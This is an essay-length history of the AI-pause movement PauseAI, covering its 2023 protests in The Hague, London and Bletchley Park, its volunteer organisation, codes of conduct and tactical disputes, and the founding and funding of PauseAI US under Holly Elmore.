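The protest was planned for 4 to 5 pm at Wijnhaven, in the centre of The Hague near the central station and beside the towers of the ministries of the Interior and of Justice. The location was probably deliberate, because the Interior Ministry's state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, was responsible for digital policy and had recently had to answer for the government on this subject. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the official record of written questions in the Dutch parliament, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked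 her on 30 March, one day after the open letter became world news, about the concerns of "hundreds of prominent figures in technology". Leijten asked whether Van Huffelen recognised the criticism that AI's potential to disrupt society was getting too little attention.

Van Huffelen replied on 27 June, also on behalf of the minister of Economic Affairs. Responsibility for AI was therefore divided between at least two ministries, and neither had treated the letter as urgent. Ministers are supposed to answer such questions within three weeks, but this reply took nearly three months. The delay illustrated PauseAI's complaint that governments were too slow, though it is not clear that the protesters knew about it.

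The only known report of what happened is an update the Campaign for AI Safety published later that month. Activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked to local residents, and there were "moments of camaraderie". The campaign did not say how many people attended, or identify the speakers or anyone in government who came out to listen. The protest took place late on a Friday afternoon in the middle of the summer holidays, so passers-by probably heard more of the speeches than officials did.

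PauseAI published its press release in English and Dutch, as it had for Brussels. The two available descriptions of its request differ. On its website, PauseAI summarised the aim as demanding "a pause on dangerous AI development", while the campaign wrote that the activists had called on their government to give priority to reducing the risks of AI. The second request is much easier to agree to, since a minister could accept it and still support Dutch AI companies. It may be a loose summary by an Australian ally, but it resembles the Dutch petition of that June, in which Meindertsma had toned down the talk of extinction to get more people to sign.

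The protest attracted little attention, even in the Netherlands. PauseAI's list of press coverage from early 2024 included *Time*, *Wired*, Politico, Euronews and several podcasts, but no Dutch newspaper or broadcaster. The list is only weak evidence that no Dutch reporter came, because it also omitted van Heezik's long article in *De Groene Amsterdammer* from November 2023. Still, nobody seems to have cited a Dutch news report of the protest since.

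The turnout in The Hague was probably below 20, if Meindertsma remembered the largest protest correctly. Dutch protests stayed small even after the movement became far better known. PauseAI (2025) counted around 25 people at one in Amsterdam in December 2025. PauseAI also leaves the Hague protest out of the milestones in its short history, which go from the Brussels protest in May 2023 to Bletchley Park in November, although the group first addressed its own country's government in The Hague.

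### The international protest of 21 October

After August the volunteers concentrated on the approaching summit. They announced an international protest for Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the summit opened, so that people in each country could ask their own delegates to argue for a pause. Before then, on 29 September, Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's offices in the San Francisco area, but PauseAI does not count it as one of its official protests. Of the eight countries on PauseAI's final list for the October protest, all but Denmark later signed the summit's declaration in their own name.

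The organisers gave conflicting figures for this protest. The day before it, their notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed "7 locations in 6 countries": San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. PauseAI's press release announced protests in eight countries, with one city for each. It added Jerusalem and Berlin and left out Boston. If every protest on either list took place, there were protests in nine cities in eight countries.

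It is not clear that protests took place in all seven countries. PauseAI's page for the event opened with the list of seven and invited readers to add their own country, so Jerusalem and Berlin were probably late additions that nobody copied to the other list. Israel had been at war for two weeks, which would have made a protest about AI in Jerusalem difficult. Another group, Align the World, organised the protest in Ottawa. The Campaign for AI Safety later wrote of "voices around the world" and referred readers to pictures and speeches on LinkedIn, but did not list the cities or say how many people protested. Six countries is the safer figure because both lists include them.

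PauseAI expected the October protest to be the largest ever for a moratorium on AI "by a wide margin". It may well have been, since earlier ones had been small. It was held in nine places with no more than 20 people at any of them, so the total was at most 180 and probably much lower. By PauseAI's own count, more than 300 people joined a single march in London in February 2026. The organisers of the October protest had argued in their notice that attendance was the one contribution that neither money nor clever arguments could replace, because people instinctively understand a crowd, so it is odd that they published no attendance figures.

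The one independent account, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), was written before the event. Stewart told Foot that he expected his "biggest protest yet" in Parliament Square from 2 pm. He first raised lost jobs, disinformation and the use of AI by courts in sentencing, then cheap mass surveillance by governments, and finally an AI takeover. These worries were broader than those in PauseAI's press releases and closer to the concerns of the open letter's critics. Stewart had grown more worried about the technology since May but "slightly more optimistic about the politicians", because the British government seemed to take the matter more seriously than others did. Foot also reported that world leaders would meet at a secret location in the capital, though in August the government had named Bletchley Park, about 70 kilometres away, as the venue.

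Paul Scully, the minister for technology, responded by praising the AI Standards Hub, a British body that helps to develop technical standards. Such standards specify how companies should test or document a product but do not stop anyone from making it, so Scully had not addressed the protesters' request.

PauseAI wrote that over 70 per cent of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60 per cent wanted rules to prevent superintelligence. In a British YouGov poll that month, commissioned by the campaign group Control AI, 74 per cent thought it important to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than people. Few people signed a petition to the British government for a global moratorium, which a supporter named Greg Colbourn had started. It had 38 signatures at the beginning of August and 48 in late October, far below the 10,000 at which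 the government has to respond. Agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds, so the polls show that many people were willing to accept a ban, but not that they cared enough to ask for one.

In the release, Meindertsma also said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055 and that the average prediction was now 2026. The 2026 date most likely came from a question about "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions. That question set a lower bar than matching people at everything, so he seems to have compared forecasts of two different things. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters had moved the date for weakly general AI back to August 2028 and expected the first general AI system in October 2032. AI progress since 2023 has been very fast, but the forecast PauseAI relied on for its sense of urgency was too early.

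### Bletchley Park

PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park on 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit. Its announcement was friendlier to the government than its announcements in June. PauseAI wrote that Britain was "on a roll" because it had acknowledged nearly every risk, spent £100 million on AI safety and announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, but that "good is not good enough".

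Rowley (2023), who had no ties to the movement, reported from this protest for the *Islington Tribune* in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*. The whole park was behind high metal fences and road blocks, and police patrolled the edges on horseback, on bicycles and on foot. In heavy rain, the protesters carried placards that read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One of them, Kabir Kumar, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult. He expected that an AI smarter than people would use up the resources they need or make the planet unlivable, perhaps by creating a nuclear winter to cool its servers. He doubted that the summit's results would be enough to prevent this.

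Rowley did not count the protesters. She could not get close enough to see the park's grass, so delegates would have seen the protest only if they drove past it. PauseAI says *New Scientist* also covered the protest.

Inside, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which the government published that day. The United States and China signed it. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023*, they promised to work together to identify shared risks and build policies based on them. The declaration was not binding and put no limit on training.

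On the second day of the summit, governments and leading companies also set out a plan for testing the safety of frontier models and commissioned a report on the state of the science, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, said the summit "moved the world forward on AI safety", while The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* called concrete action "elusive".

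In the press release, PauseAI repeated a statement Meindertsma had made in October, before the declaration, that he was glad Britain was "spearheading AI safety" but did not see "the level of urgency that it deserves". The declaration gave him little reason to change his mind, because he had asked governments to ban companies from building a superintelligence and they had agreed only to study the risks and cooperate.

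## How the volunteers organised themselves

When PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it had no legal form and relied on volunteers, who coordinated on a Discord server and a public website. In its early 2024 list of past protests, PauseAI invited readers to "take ownership of a protest and organize it yourself", and it wrote guides for people who wanted to try.

### Joining and finding something to do

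A newcomer could fill in a form on the website or go straight to Discord. According to PauseAI's current description, an automatic message alerts the onboarding team, and one of its members invites the newcomer to a one-to-one call and asks them to join a team, help a local group or start a new one. The onboarding team had much the same job in 2024.

That year PauseAI listed 19 teams. Outreach volunteers emailed strangers about AI risk, the data science team ran surveys to find out which arguments convinced people, and artists made posters and other visual work "without using AI art". Eleven people led the 19 teams, and four of them led 12 between them: Meindertsma, Felix De Simone, Chris Gerrby and Maxime Fournes, who later became chief executive.

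The Discord server grew from about 800 people around the end of 2023 to more than 1,500 in 2024. It averaged 100 messages a day, so a typical member wrote at most about once a fortnight. When the server had passed 2,000 members, PauseAI counted just over 100 volunteers, or about one member in 20. Members who never wrote on Discord could still come to a protest or email a politician, but the membership figures give little indication of how many did.

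Discord probably put some people off. In a thread called *Alternative to Discord*, apparently from July 2024, a volunteer argued that the best tool was the one newcomers would use "instead of discarding it altogether as overwhelming", and opened a trial channel on Telegram. PauseAI kept Discord for its central work, but recommends that local groups use whatever chat app is popular in their area, such as WhatsApp or Signal, and post an invitation link on the Discord server so that others can find them.

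By early 2024 PauseAI also had web pages for people who wanted to act alone. They included replies to sceptics, tips on lobbying, a guide to writing letters to people in power and an article on the psychology of thinking about the end of the world. Meindertsma wrote a web application, the email builder, that helped people compose a message to a politician, and he gave workshops on writing to representatives. He believed that this less visible lobbying had achieved more than the protests, and that he had spent far more of his own time on it. On its donations page, PauseAI claimed more than 15 protests and more than 100 other events, such as lobbying workshops and flyering sessions.

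Volunteers found lobbying harder than the guides suggest. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of the Australian chapter recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the first meeting, a staff member said AI policy was not the politician's department and no constituent had ever raised the subject. The chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies and offers to send an experienced volunteer to meetings. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after just one letter.

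### Holding a protest

On the website, PauseAI described its guide to organising a protest with the words "It's not very hard!" The guide grew during 2024, and by late that year PauseAI was giving organisers something close to a timetable:

| When | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Ask for help on Discord; choose a place, a date and a demand; write a press release; put up a web page and an event page |
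| About two weeks before | Announce the protest on social media |
| One week before | Hand out flyers near the site at the same hour |
| 24 to 48 hours before | Send journalists the press release and offer interviews |
| The day before | Announce the protest again |
| On the day | Give speeches, talk to passers-by and reporters, film everything |
| Afterwards | Have drinks, collect the pictures, publish the best ones |

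The timetable has no step for notifying the authorities. The omission matters little in England for a protest that stays in one place, because the law generally requires organisers to tell the police in advance only about marches. In the Netherlands, municipalities can require notice of any demonstration, and the mayor can set conditions. An organiser in The Hague who relied only on the guide could have broken the rules without knowing it. PauseAI's guide for local groups advises checking whether an outdoor venue requires a permit, but this advice appears in a note about finding free meeting rooms and parks.

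PauseAI advised choosing a place that matched the message, such as a company's head office or a ministry, and if possible a date with a relevant event nearby. The Melbourne protest outside Sam Altman's talk in June 2023 had followed this pattern. Organisers could add a page to the website themselves or send their text to the people who ran it. They could print a ready-made flyer and claim back the cost. For larger items such as big props, they could apply for a microgrant from PauseAI's community fund.

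Much of the advice concerned the press. Signs were supposed to use thick letters, few words and PauseAI's orange, and to avoid swearing because the media often will not publish it. Someone who was not protesting was supposed to take the pictures. In the 2024 guide, PauseAI recommended close-ups because they make a protest "feel more crowded". This is common campaigning advice, but it may help explain why the group published many pictures of its early protests but few attendance figures.

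PauseAI's guide *Writing Press Releases for Protests* told volunteers to write in the third person, keep the text "entirely fact-based" and put opinions only in quotations. Volunteers repeatedly broke the rule about facts in 2023 by copying a misquotation of Bill Gates from one release to the next. The guide has no step for checking a claim against its source, so an organiser who reused an old release would repeat its mistakes.

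PauseAI told readers that a one-person protest could have a big impact if the media noticed. A first-time organiser could therefore start without money, a crowd or permission from headquarters.

### The code of conduct

PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* contains eight pledges. Protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, treat police and bystanders with respect, obey the law, report hazards and violations, and welcome people from different backgrounds. They also promise solidarity with the movement and, under the heading "Action over doom", a focus on solutions. The bans on verbal aggression and offensive language cover much of what counts as harassment, though the protest code does not use the word. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* for meetings and online spaces later banned harassment explicitly and gave the address of a person members could report it to.

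PauseAI defended nonviolence mainly as good tactics, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause". It gave a similar reason for politeness. On its values page, it wrote that members had to be "extra careful to not look crazy" because people often dismissed its concerns as crazy, and it encouraged them to mention how many of them had technical backgrounds. People who disagree about ethics can easily accept a tactical argument, but it is less secure than a moral rule, because a member who came to believe violence would work would no longer have a reason to refrain from it.

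The pledge to obey the law ruled out peaceful civil disobedience as well as violence. Climate activists often block roads or sit in doorways and expect the police to arrest them. PauseAI protesters could not do this, because the code required them to follow police instructions unless those instructions conflicted with their rights or safety.

The solidarity pledge is the most doubtful one. Protesters promise to avoid statements that "may undermine the message or reputation of the movement", but PauseAI says on its values page that it wants to be open to criticism, including the possibility that it is wrong about how to prevent AI risks. Someone who found an error in a press release could reasonably wonder which applied.

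### Disagreements over tactics and message

A dispute over whether to break the law split the movement in 2024. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, wanted civil disobedience. Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out." The two founded Stop AI, which announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance for that October.

Each side had a reasonable argument. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of Stop AI's organisers accepted that a small group could do little more than be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company. But PauseAI also wanted attention from its protests, and lawful pickets of ten or twenty people often got very little. On the other hand, a group whose members risk arrest recruits mainly from people who can take that risk, and PauseAI hoped to attract parents, teachers and people with jobs in technology.

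Volunteers disagreed over PauseAI's message. The group began out of fear that AI could cause human extinction, but many people joined with other complaints about AI. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He said the chapter focused on extinction when talking to politicians, and tried to steer conversations back to it when people raised subjects such as data centres. Another commenter thought the British group was much less disciplined about this.

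A PauseAI supporter who commented on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* objected to the label "anti-AI" and said the group was only "anti-AGI". He wrote that many members worked with AI and had been excited about it, which made the risk harder for them to accept. PauseAI likewise said on its values page that it did not want "purity spirals about being against AI", in which members compete to reject the technology more completely than one another.

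The narrower message made PauseAI more credible to engineers and gave it a single demand. It also gave artists, workers who feared for their jobs and opponents of data centres less reason to stay, although PauseAI hoped to form alliances with all of them. Meindertsma had chosen a broader message for the Dutch petition of June 2023.

### The Dutch foundation

PauseAI could not easily accept donations or employ anyone until it had a legal form. In a Discord thread titled *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI* [sic], someone who was almost certainly Meindertsma proposed several bodies in different countries, with a central one in the Netherlands because he lived there and Greenpeace had its headquarters there. The thread was created on 16 November 2023, according to the timestamp in its identification number, two weeks after the protest at Bletchley Park.

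He chose a *stichting*, or foundation, over a *vereniging*, or association. A Dutch association has members who vote and appoint the board, whereas a foundation has no members and its board controls it. This suited a group with no clearly defined membership, but it also meant that the volunteers who did nearly all the work had no legal vote on how PauseAI Global spent its money or who led it.

PauseAI's central legal entity was set up after those in the UK and US. According to a 2024 version of PauseAI's *Legal information*, PauseAI UK became a company on 28 December 2023 and PauseAI US registered in California on 24 January 2024. Stichting PauseAI, the legal entity behind PauseAI Global, followed on 13 February 2024. Its stated goal is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI".

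Meindertsma became chairman, Michiel van den Ingh treasurer and Otto Barten secretary. Barten's seat gave his Existential Risk Observatory its first formal connection to the movement. Board members receive no pay, only reimbursement for their expenses. The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for charities, so donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income.

PauseAI had little money at first. In late 2024 it wrote that it still could not afford to hire anyone full time. In an undated plan, probably from later, it reported about €90,000 in the bank and more than €40,000 already spent on microgrants. It also had a Google grant of $10,000 a month in free advertising. With the €90,000 it intended to hire an organising director to recruit and train volunteers. A further €200,000 would pay for specialists in social media, video and web design, and €600,000 for directors of campaigns,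 press and policy. With more than €1.2 million, PauseAI would fund national chapters and hire a public relations agency.

Organising director appears to have been the first paid job at PauseAI Global. A version of the website from 2025 or later lists that job as filled and a second vacancy, for a communications director, as closed, but PauseAI gives no date for either decision. By then, PauseAI US had a salary budget of $260,000 a year.

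The foundation paid other committed people stipends, which cost much less than salaries. In December 2025 PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to support at least ten volunteers during 2026. That came to about €2,100 each, enough to cover costs or a few weeks off work but not to live on. In the summer of 2026 the central organisation was appealing for funds again and apparently had only enough to last until October.

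Outsiders have had little way to check these sums. The foundation set its first financial year to run from February 2024 to the end of 2025, nearly 23 months, and promised a report within six months of the year's end. The 2026 version of PauseAI's *Legal Information* still refers to the report in the future tense. The page describes sources of income, including donations, merchandise and grants, but contains no accounts. An unusually long first year is legal and saves a small charity some bookkeeping, but it left donors with only PauseAI's own occasional figures for more than two years.

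### From protest to policy

PauseAI's guide for local groups contains a sample campaign that shows how the organisation expects protest to affect policy. In it, an American organiser wants a representative and two senators to support a treaty. The group publishes ten articles and letters in local newspapers, generates 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, and holds talks and protests to attract the press. Its members then meet the politicians' staff and present the proposal. The plan is based on the stated assumption that politicians respond more to visible causes with strong public pressure behind them.

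Meindertsma said that protests bring attention and new volunteers, some of whom become lobbyists, and that a recognisable name helps the lobbyists get meetings. Elmore said in *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, that protest and lobbying both aim to show officials that countries could cooperate not to build AGI "because the will and the ways are there". On this view, protests change what politicians believe about the public more than what they believe about AI.

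The evidence from 2023 only partly supports the idea that larger protests get more press coverage. A protest by five people in Brussels got an article in Politico, while the protest in The Hague, which may have been larger, apparently got no Dutch coverage. The difference was probably location, since Brussels has a large press corps that writes about technology regulation. When a protest is newsworthy because of where it takes place, a few more participants may make little difference to a reporter.

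Protests do seem to influence politicians. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) describes an experiment in which Belgian politicians watched television news items about a demonstration. The items varied in how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. Numbers and unity had the greatest effect on the politicians' opinions and intentions. PauseAI's single demand helped it appear united, but few people came to its protests. A politician who learns that 15 people came to a protest in a capital city may reasonably conclude that few voters care.

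Recruitment is a better reason to hold a small protest. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, compared places where it rained during the American Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 with places where it did not. Where dry weather let more people attend, the local movement was stronger afterwards and the Republican vote rose more in 2010. Those rallies were far larger than PauseAI's, but the results suggest that a protest can matter through the people who attend and stay involved, which fits PauseAI's advice to go for drinks afterwards. Researchers have much less data on gatherings of ten people, because studies usually rely on events that newspapers or the police recorded.

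In 2024 PauseAI overstated its case when it told organisers that protests had no "backfire" effect unless they were violent. It now says only that there is no *evidence* of one. But Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had already found such evidence in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In their experiments, people supported a movement less after reading about disruptive actions such as blocking a highway, which need not be violent. This finding is a better argument for PauseAI's rule against breaking the law than the one in its guide.

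Another experiment slightly supports Stop AI's approach. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people viewed a moderate group more favourably when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. PauseAI might have benefited in this way if the public could tell the two groups apart, but that is uncertain because their names are similar and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI.

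### Credibility among AI safety researchers

Some people who worked on AI safety feared that protests would damage their standing with companies and officials. The essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* responds that a movement would make their governance work more likely to succeed. Activists also relied on researchers, according to a volunteer from Australia, who told one that the chapter's meetings with politicians would not work if it could not point to technical research.

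People in a private group chat worried that skilful political actors could exploit the public demand for a halt. The reader who predicted that companies would take over the panel approving training runs was passing on this broader worry. His example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which American reformers set up to restrain the railways but which the railways may later have used to suppress competition. Some in the chat preferred quiet diplomacy, which is harder to take over. The reader did not think the risk outweighed the benefit of campaigning.

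One of the essay's authors agreed that the danger was real and said that PauseAI was trying to limit it with a precise demand, leaders whom members could check, and political neutrality. An Australian director gave an example of how this could work. A volunteer had proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, and the director took the idea to a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could use such guidelines as cover, as polluters had done with green labels. The quick warning is encouraging, but a company trying to mislead the movement would probably be more subtle.

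Nobody seems to have documented an official refusing to deal with AI safety researchers because of PauseAI's protests. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the speakers at a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 included Brando Benifei, who played a leading part in writing the EU's AI law, and Stuart Russell. Both presumably thought that appearing with PauseAI would not harm their reputations. But Russell had helped to draft the open letter and Benifei had long favoured regulation, so their presence does not show how PauseAI looked to officials who were still undecided.

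## How the United States got its own organisation

PauseAI US grew out of the work of Holly Elmore, who organised her first protest in September 2023. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she helped run effective altruism groups from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, which in April 2023 polled Americans about a pause.

### Leaving a job for the pause

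Elmore had heard about AI risk from other effective altruists for about ten years, but she began working on it only after the open letter. She explained why in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview. People who worried about AI had avoided politics because they thought the public would not understand the problem and politicians would think them crazy. When polls in April 2023 showed wide support for a pause, she decided these reasons no longer held. She expected others in AI safety to agree, and when they were less keen than she had hoped, she took on the work herself.

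By July 2023 she had left her job and was applying for money on Manifund, a website where people publicly ask for charitable grants. She requested $85,000 for six months, including $50,000 for her salary, and said she might found an organisation in that time. She was living on a gift covering two months of expenses from Greg Colbourn, the supporter who started the British petition for a moratorium.

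She planned to build up a body of "medium-information" voters, like ordinary environmentalists, who are not experts but understand the main issues, join groups and vote accordingly. Her ideas included an online forum, demonstrations and suing AI laboratories for building weapons of mass destruction. She admitted that she knew little about machine learning, but thought the case for waiting did not depend on the details. That is reasonable for recruiting voters, but it would not be enough for drafting a law, because the limits in PauseAI's proposal are technical.

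She took her theory of how protest works from animal campaigning. In *Holly Elmore* (2023), a comment on her application, she argued that groups that persuade companies to use larger cages owe part of their success to more confrontational groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members have taken animals from farms without permission. She thought AI safety had plenty of people negotiating quietly but hardly anyone applying public pressure.

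### The protest at Meta

Elmore's first protest took place at 4 pm on Friday 29 September 2023 outside Meta's building at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco. She was protesting against Meta's practice of publishing the weights of its language models, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model behaves. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that July.

Most companies keep their models' weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Meta had also published a version of Llama 2 without any safety training. In the press release, published by insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore called releasing weights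 "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. She wanted regulators to treat AI like medicines or aeroplanes, whose makers must show that they are safe before selling them.

Elmore's argument about irreversibility is strong, but her claim that Llama 2 was already dangerous was weaker. The release said researchers had found that language models could help with phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and biological attacks, but it didn't show that Llama 2 made any of these much easier. When Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe", Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that she was using "unsafe" in two senses. Llama 2 could write offensive text, but the protest was motivated by worry about much more capable successors.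 He feared that in five or ten years people would dismiss warnings about extinction because earlier alarms had proved false. Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for animals, replied that the public does not register such distinctions and that precision matters more in drafting laws.

Ngo also noticed that two of Elmore's complaints conflicted. She had accused Meta of falsely calling Llama "open source", since its licence restricts what users may do. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that Meta could respond by removing the restrictions, and the protesters would then have to complain that it had made things worse. Elmore deleted the point before the protest and wrote, "I am learning!"

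Supporters of open models answered the main argument by saying that only openness could ensure trust in the technology, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. DailyAI also reported their argument that openness spreads control of AI more widely. Both benefits are real, and for a model as limited as Llama 2 they may well have outweighed the harm. But they do not grow at the same rate as the danger, so a company that publishes weights needs some point at which it would stop. Meta continued after the protest, releasing the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024.

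The interviewer for The Inside View remembered about ten people at the protest. Elmore said there were 25, and he admitted he had not counted. Her figure is higher than the 20 or so that Meindertsma gave for PauseAI's largest protest of 2023. Meindertsma may have left out her protest, since PauseAI's own list marks it "not officially PauseAI", or he may have been guessing.

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, came with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could not think of anything else short that he fully believed. A few weeks later jacobjacob published a long discussion between him and Holly Elmore, *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that people who see a "Pause AI" sign learn that AI is dangerous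 and that it is possible not to build it, rather than a detailed policy. By the end Miles thought that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he still doubted that campaigning for a pause would help. Elmore mentioned that an organiser of the October protest was surer about the campaigning than about the pause.

Elmore therefore started separately from the Dutch group. PauseAI's volunteers had announced the picket at OpenAI in May 2023, and no evidence connects her with it. In October jacobjacob still called her an "independent AI Pause organizer". She joined forces with PauseAI that month, when she ran the San Francisco event, held in a park, for its international day of protest. She later said there were seven protests around the world that day, which matches the shorter of the organisers' two lists.

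The October protest got much less press than the one at Meta, even though Elmore had prepared for reporters this time and her volunteers wore orange shirts. She thought this was because many journalists already had complaints about Meta, and because a protest outside a company's office has an obvious opponent, unlike a gathering in a park about a summit in another country. This was partly why she chose OpenAI for her next protest.

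### OpenAI, 12 February 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. A week later *Time* reported that OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore had already planned a protest at OpenAI because it was the leading developer, and the news gave her a specific demand. PauseAI (2024) called on the company to end its work with the Pentagon and accept no military clients, arguing that a company that revises its ethical limits for convenience cannot be trusted with more powerful systems.

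She did not expect OpenAI to agree. In the interview she said that small demands felt "very performative" and that she had never recruited anybody with one. Such demands made the protesters look reasonable and gave reporters a reason to write. She mainly wanted to reach OpenAI's staff, whom she hoped to meet as they left work. She knew people who had joined the company, and she thought they would not have done so if their friends had disapproved.

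Elmore made a serious mistake in the publicity by saying at first that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform* she wrote that she was "horrified" to find out that the change was to the usage policy, which is much less serious. She spent hours correcting the error wherever she could find it and told the protesters' group chat. The interviewer had warned her that it was risky to accuse a company without knowing what it was doing for the military. She had answered that OpenAI kept such things secret, so waiting for certainty meant never protesting. According to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, the work turned out to include cybersecurity, which is quite different from building weapons.

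PauseAI's partner was Sam Kirchner's group, No AGI. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported "dozens" of people outside the building on the Monday evening and described how the two groups differed. Elmore wanted to halt development until it was safe. Kirchner thought nobody should build AGI even if it were safe, because people would lose the meaning they find in work. He called this "the psychological threat" and suggested research on copying the human brain into a computer instead. Elmore's sharpest point was that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but was back within days when it tried that November.

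The protest got more coverage than any PauseAI had held before. PauseAI lists five reports, by *Futurism*, NewsBytes, VentureBeat and others. Two of the headlines used "surround" or "swarm" to describe what the protesters did at the office, though there were only a few dozen of them on the pavement. PauseAI counts the protest among its milestones, but it did not change OpenAI's policy. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters again in 2026, chanting "we don't want a robot war".

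### A charity of its own

PauseAI US registered in California on 24 January 2024, 19 days before the protest at OpenAI. Elmore had already been working under the name for some time, which probably explains why *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the introduction to an interview with her on the website Foom, dates the founding to "2023/2024".

The donor Michael Dickens asked her in late 2024 why there had to be two organisations. He would have preferred to give to one and let it decide where to spend the money. PauseAI US replied that it lobbied and had to follow American lobbying law closely. It was seeking status as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. American law limits how much such charities can lobby, and an organisation that controls its own spending can more easily stay within the limit.

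Until the tax authorities approved the application, Manifund acted as fiscal sponsor for PauseAI US. Donors gave to Manifund's charity, which passed the money on for a 5 per cent fee. The approval came around the end of 2024, and PauseAI US then closed its page on Manifund's site to save the fee. It has since cut ties with Manifund, saying it did so because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

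By November 2024 the organisation had three full-time employees. Elmore was executive director. Felix De Simone, a former climate canvassing organiser, lobbied Congress from Washington and taught volunteers to write to their representatives. Lee Green, a consultant with more than twenty years' experience, had just joined to run operations. The organisation needed a little under $300,000: $260,000 for salaries, up to $15,000 a year for events and about $24,000 for running costs.

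PauseAI US nearly ran out of money that autumn. It had received several speculation grants, which are quick early payments, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a programme financed largely by Jaan Tallinn. Elmore wrote that she was "caught off-guard" when the fund's main round gave her nothing. The group had enough money to last until the end of the year. According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, would not support the group "for political reasons".

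The appeal on Manifund asked for $150,000 to fund the organisation until the middle of 2025. PauseAI US recorded twelve gifts totalling exactly $100,000, including one of $90,000. That gift almost certainly came from Colbourn, who wrote that he had given one bitcoin, then worth about that much. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a summary of American tax filings, lists the same $100,000 as the organisation's only recorded grant. It omits the speculation grants, perhaps because an individual paid them. PauseAI US truthfully advertised its independence from AI companies and Open Philanthropy, but it had come to depend heavily on Colbourn, who had also paid for Elmore's first two months.

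### PauseAI US and PauseAI Global

Dickens also asked which of the two organisations deserved his money. Elmore recommended her own, while acknowledging that she was biased. Her answer is the fullest statement of how they differed at the end of 2024:

| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Helps new national groups to start | A national group |
| Full-time staff | None | Three |
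| Who leads | Meindertsma, alongside his company, and volunteers | Paid employees |
| Use of money | Stipends for volunteers | Salaries for people who coordinate volunteers |
| Lobbying | Occasional projects | A dedicated lobbyist |
| Main way to take part | A large Discord server, open to any country | Local groups that meet in person |

Elmore thought Global's online community attracted people who preferred to stay online, although local groups were the priority for both organisations. She also called it "poor planning" to put volunteers in charge. The criticism was fair at the time, and Global later hired staff and appointed a chief executive. But stipends suited a movement with little money spread over many countries, and the American model worked only as long as someone could raise nearly $300,000 a year. Elmore considered the two organisations complementary and wanted donors to fund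 both. PauseAI describes a similar arrangement, in which national organisations run their own campaigns and Global coordinates.

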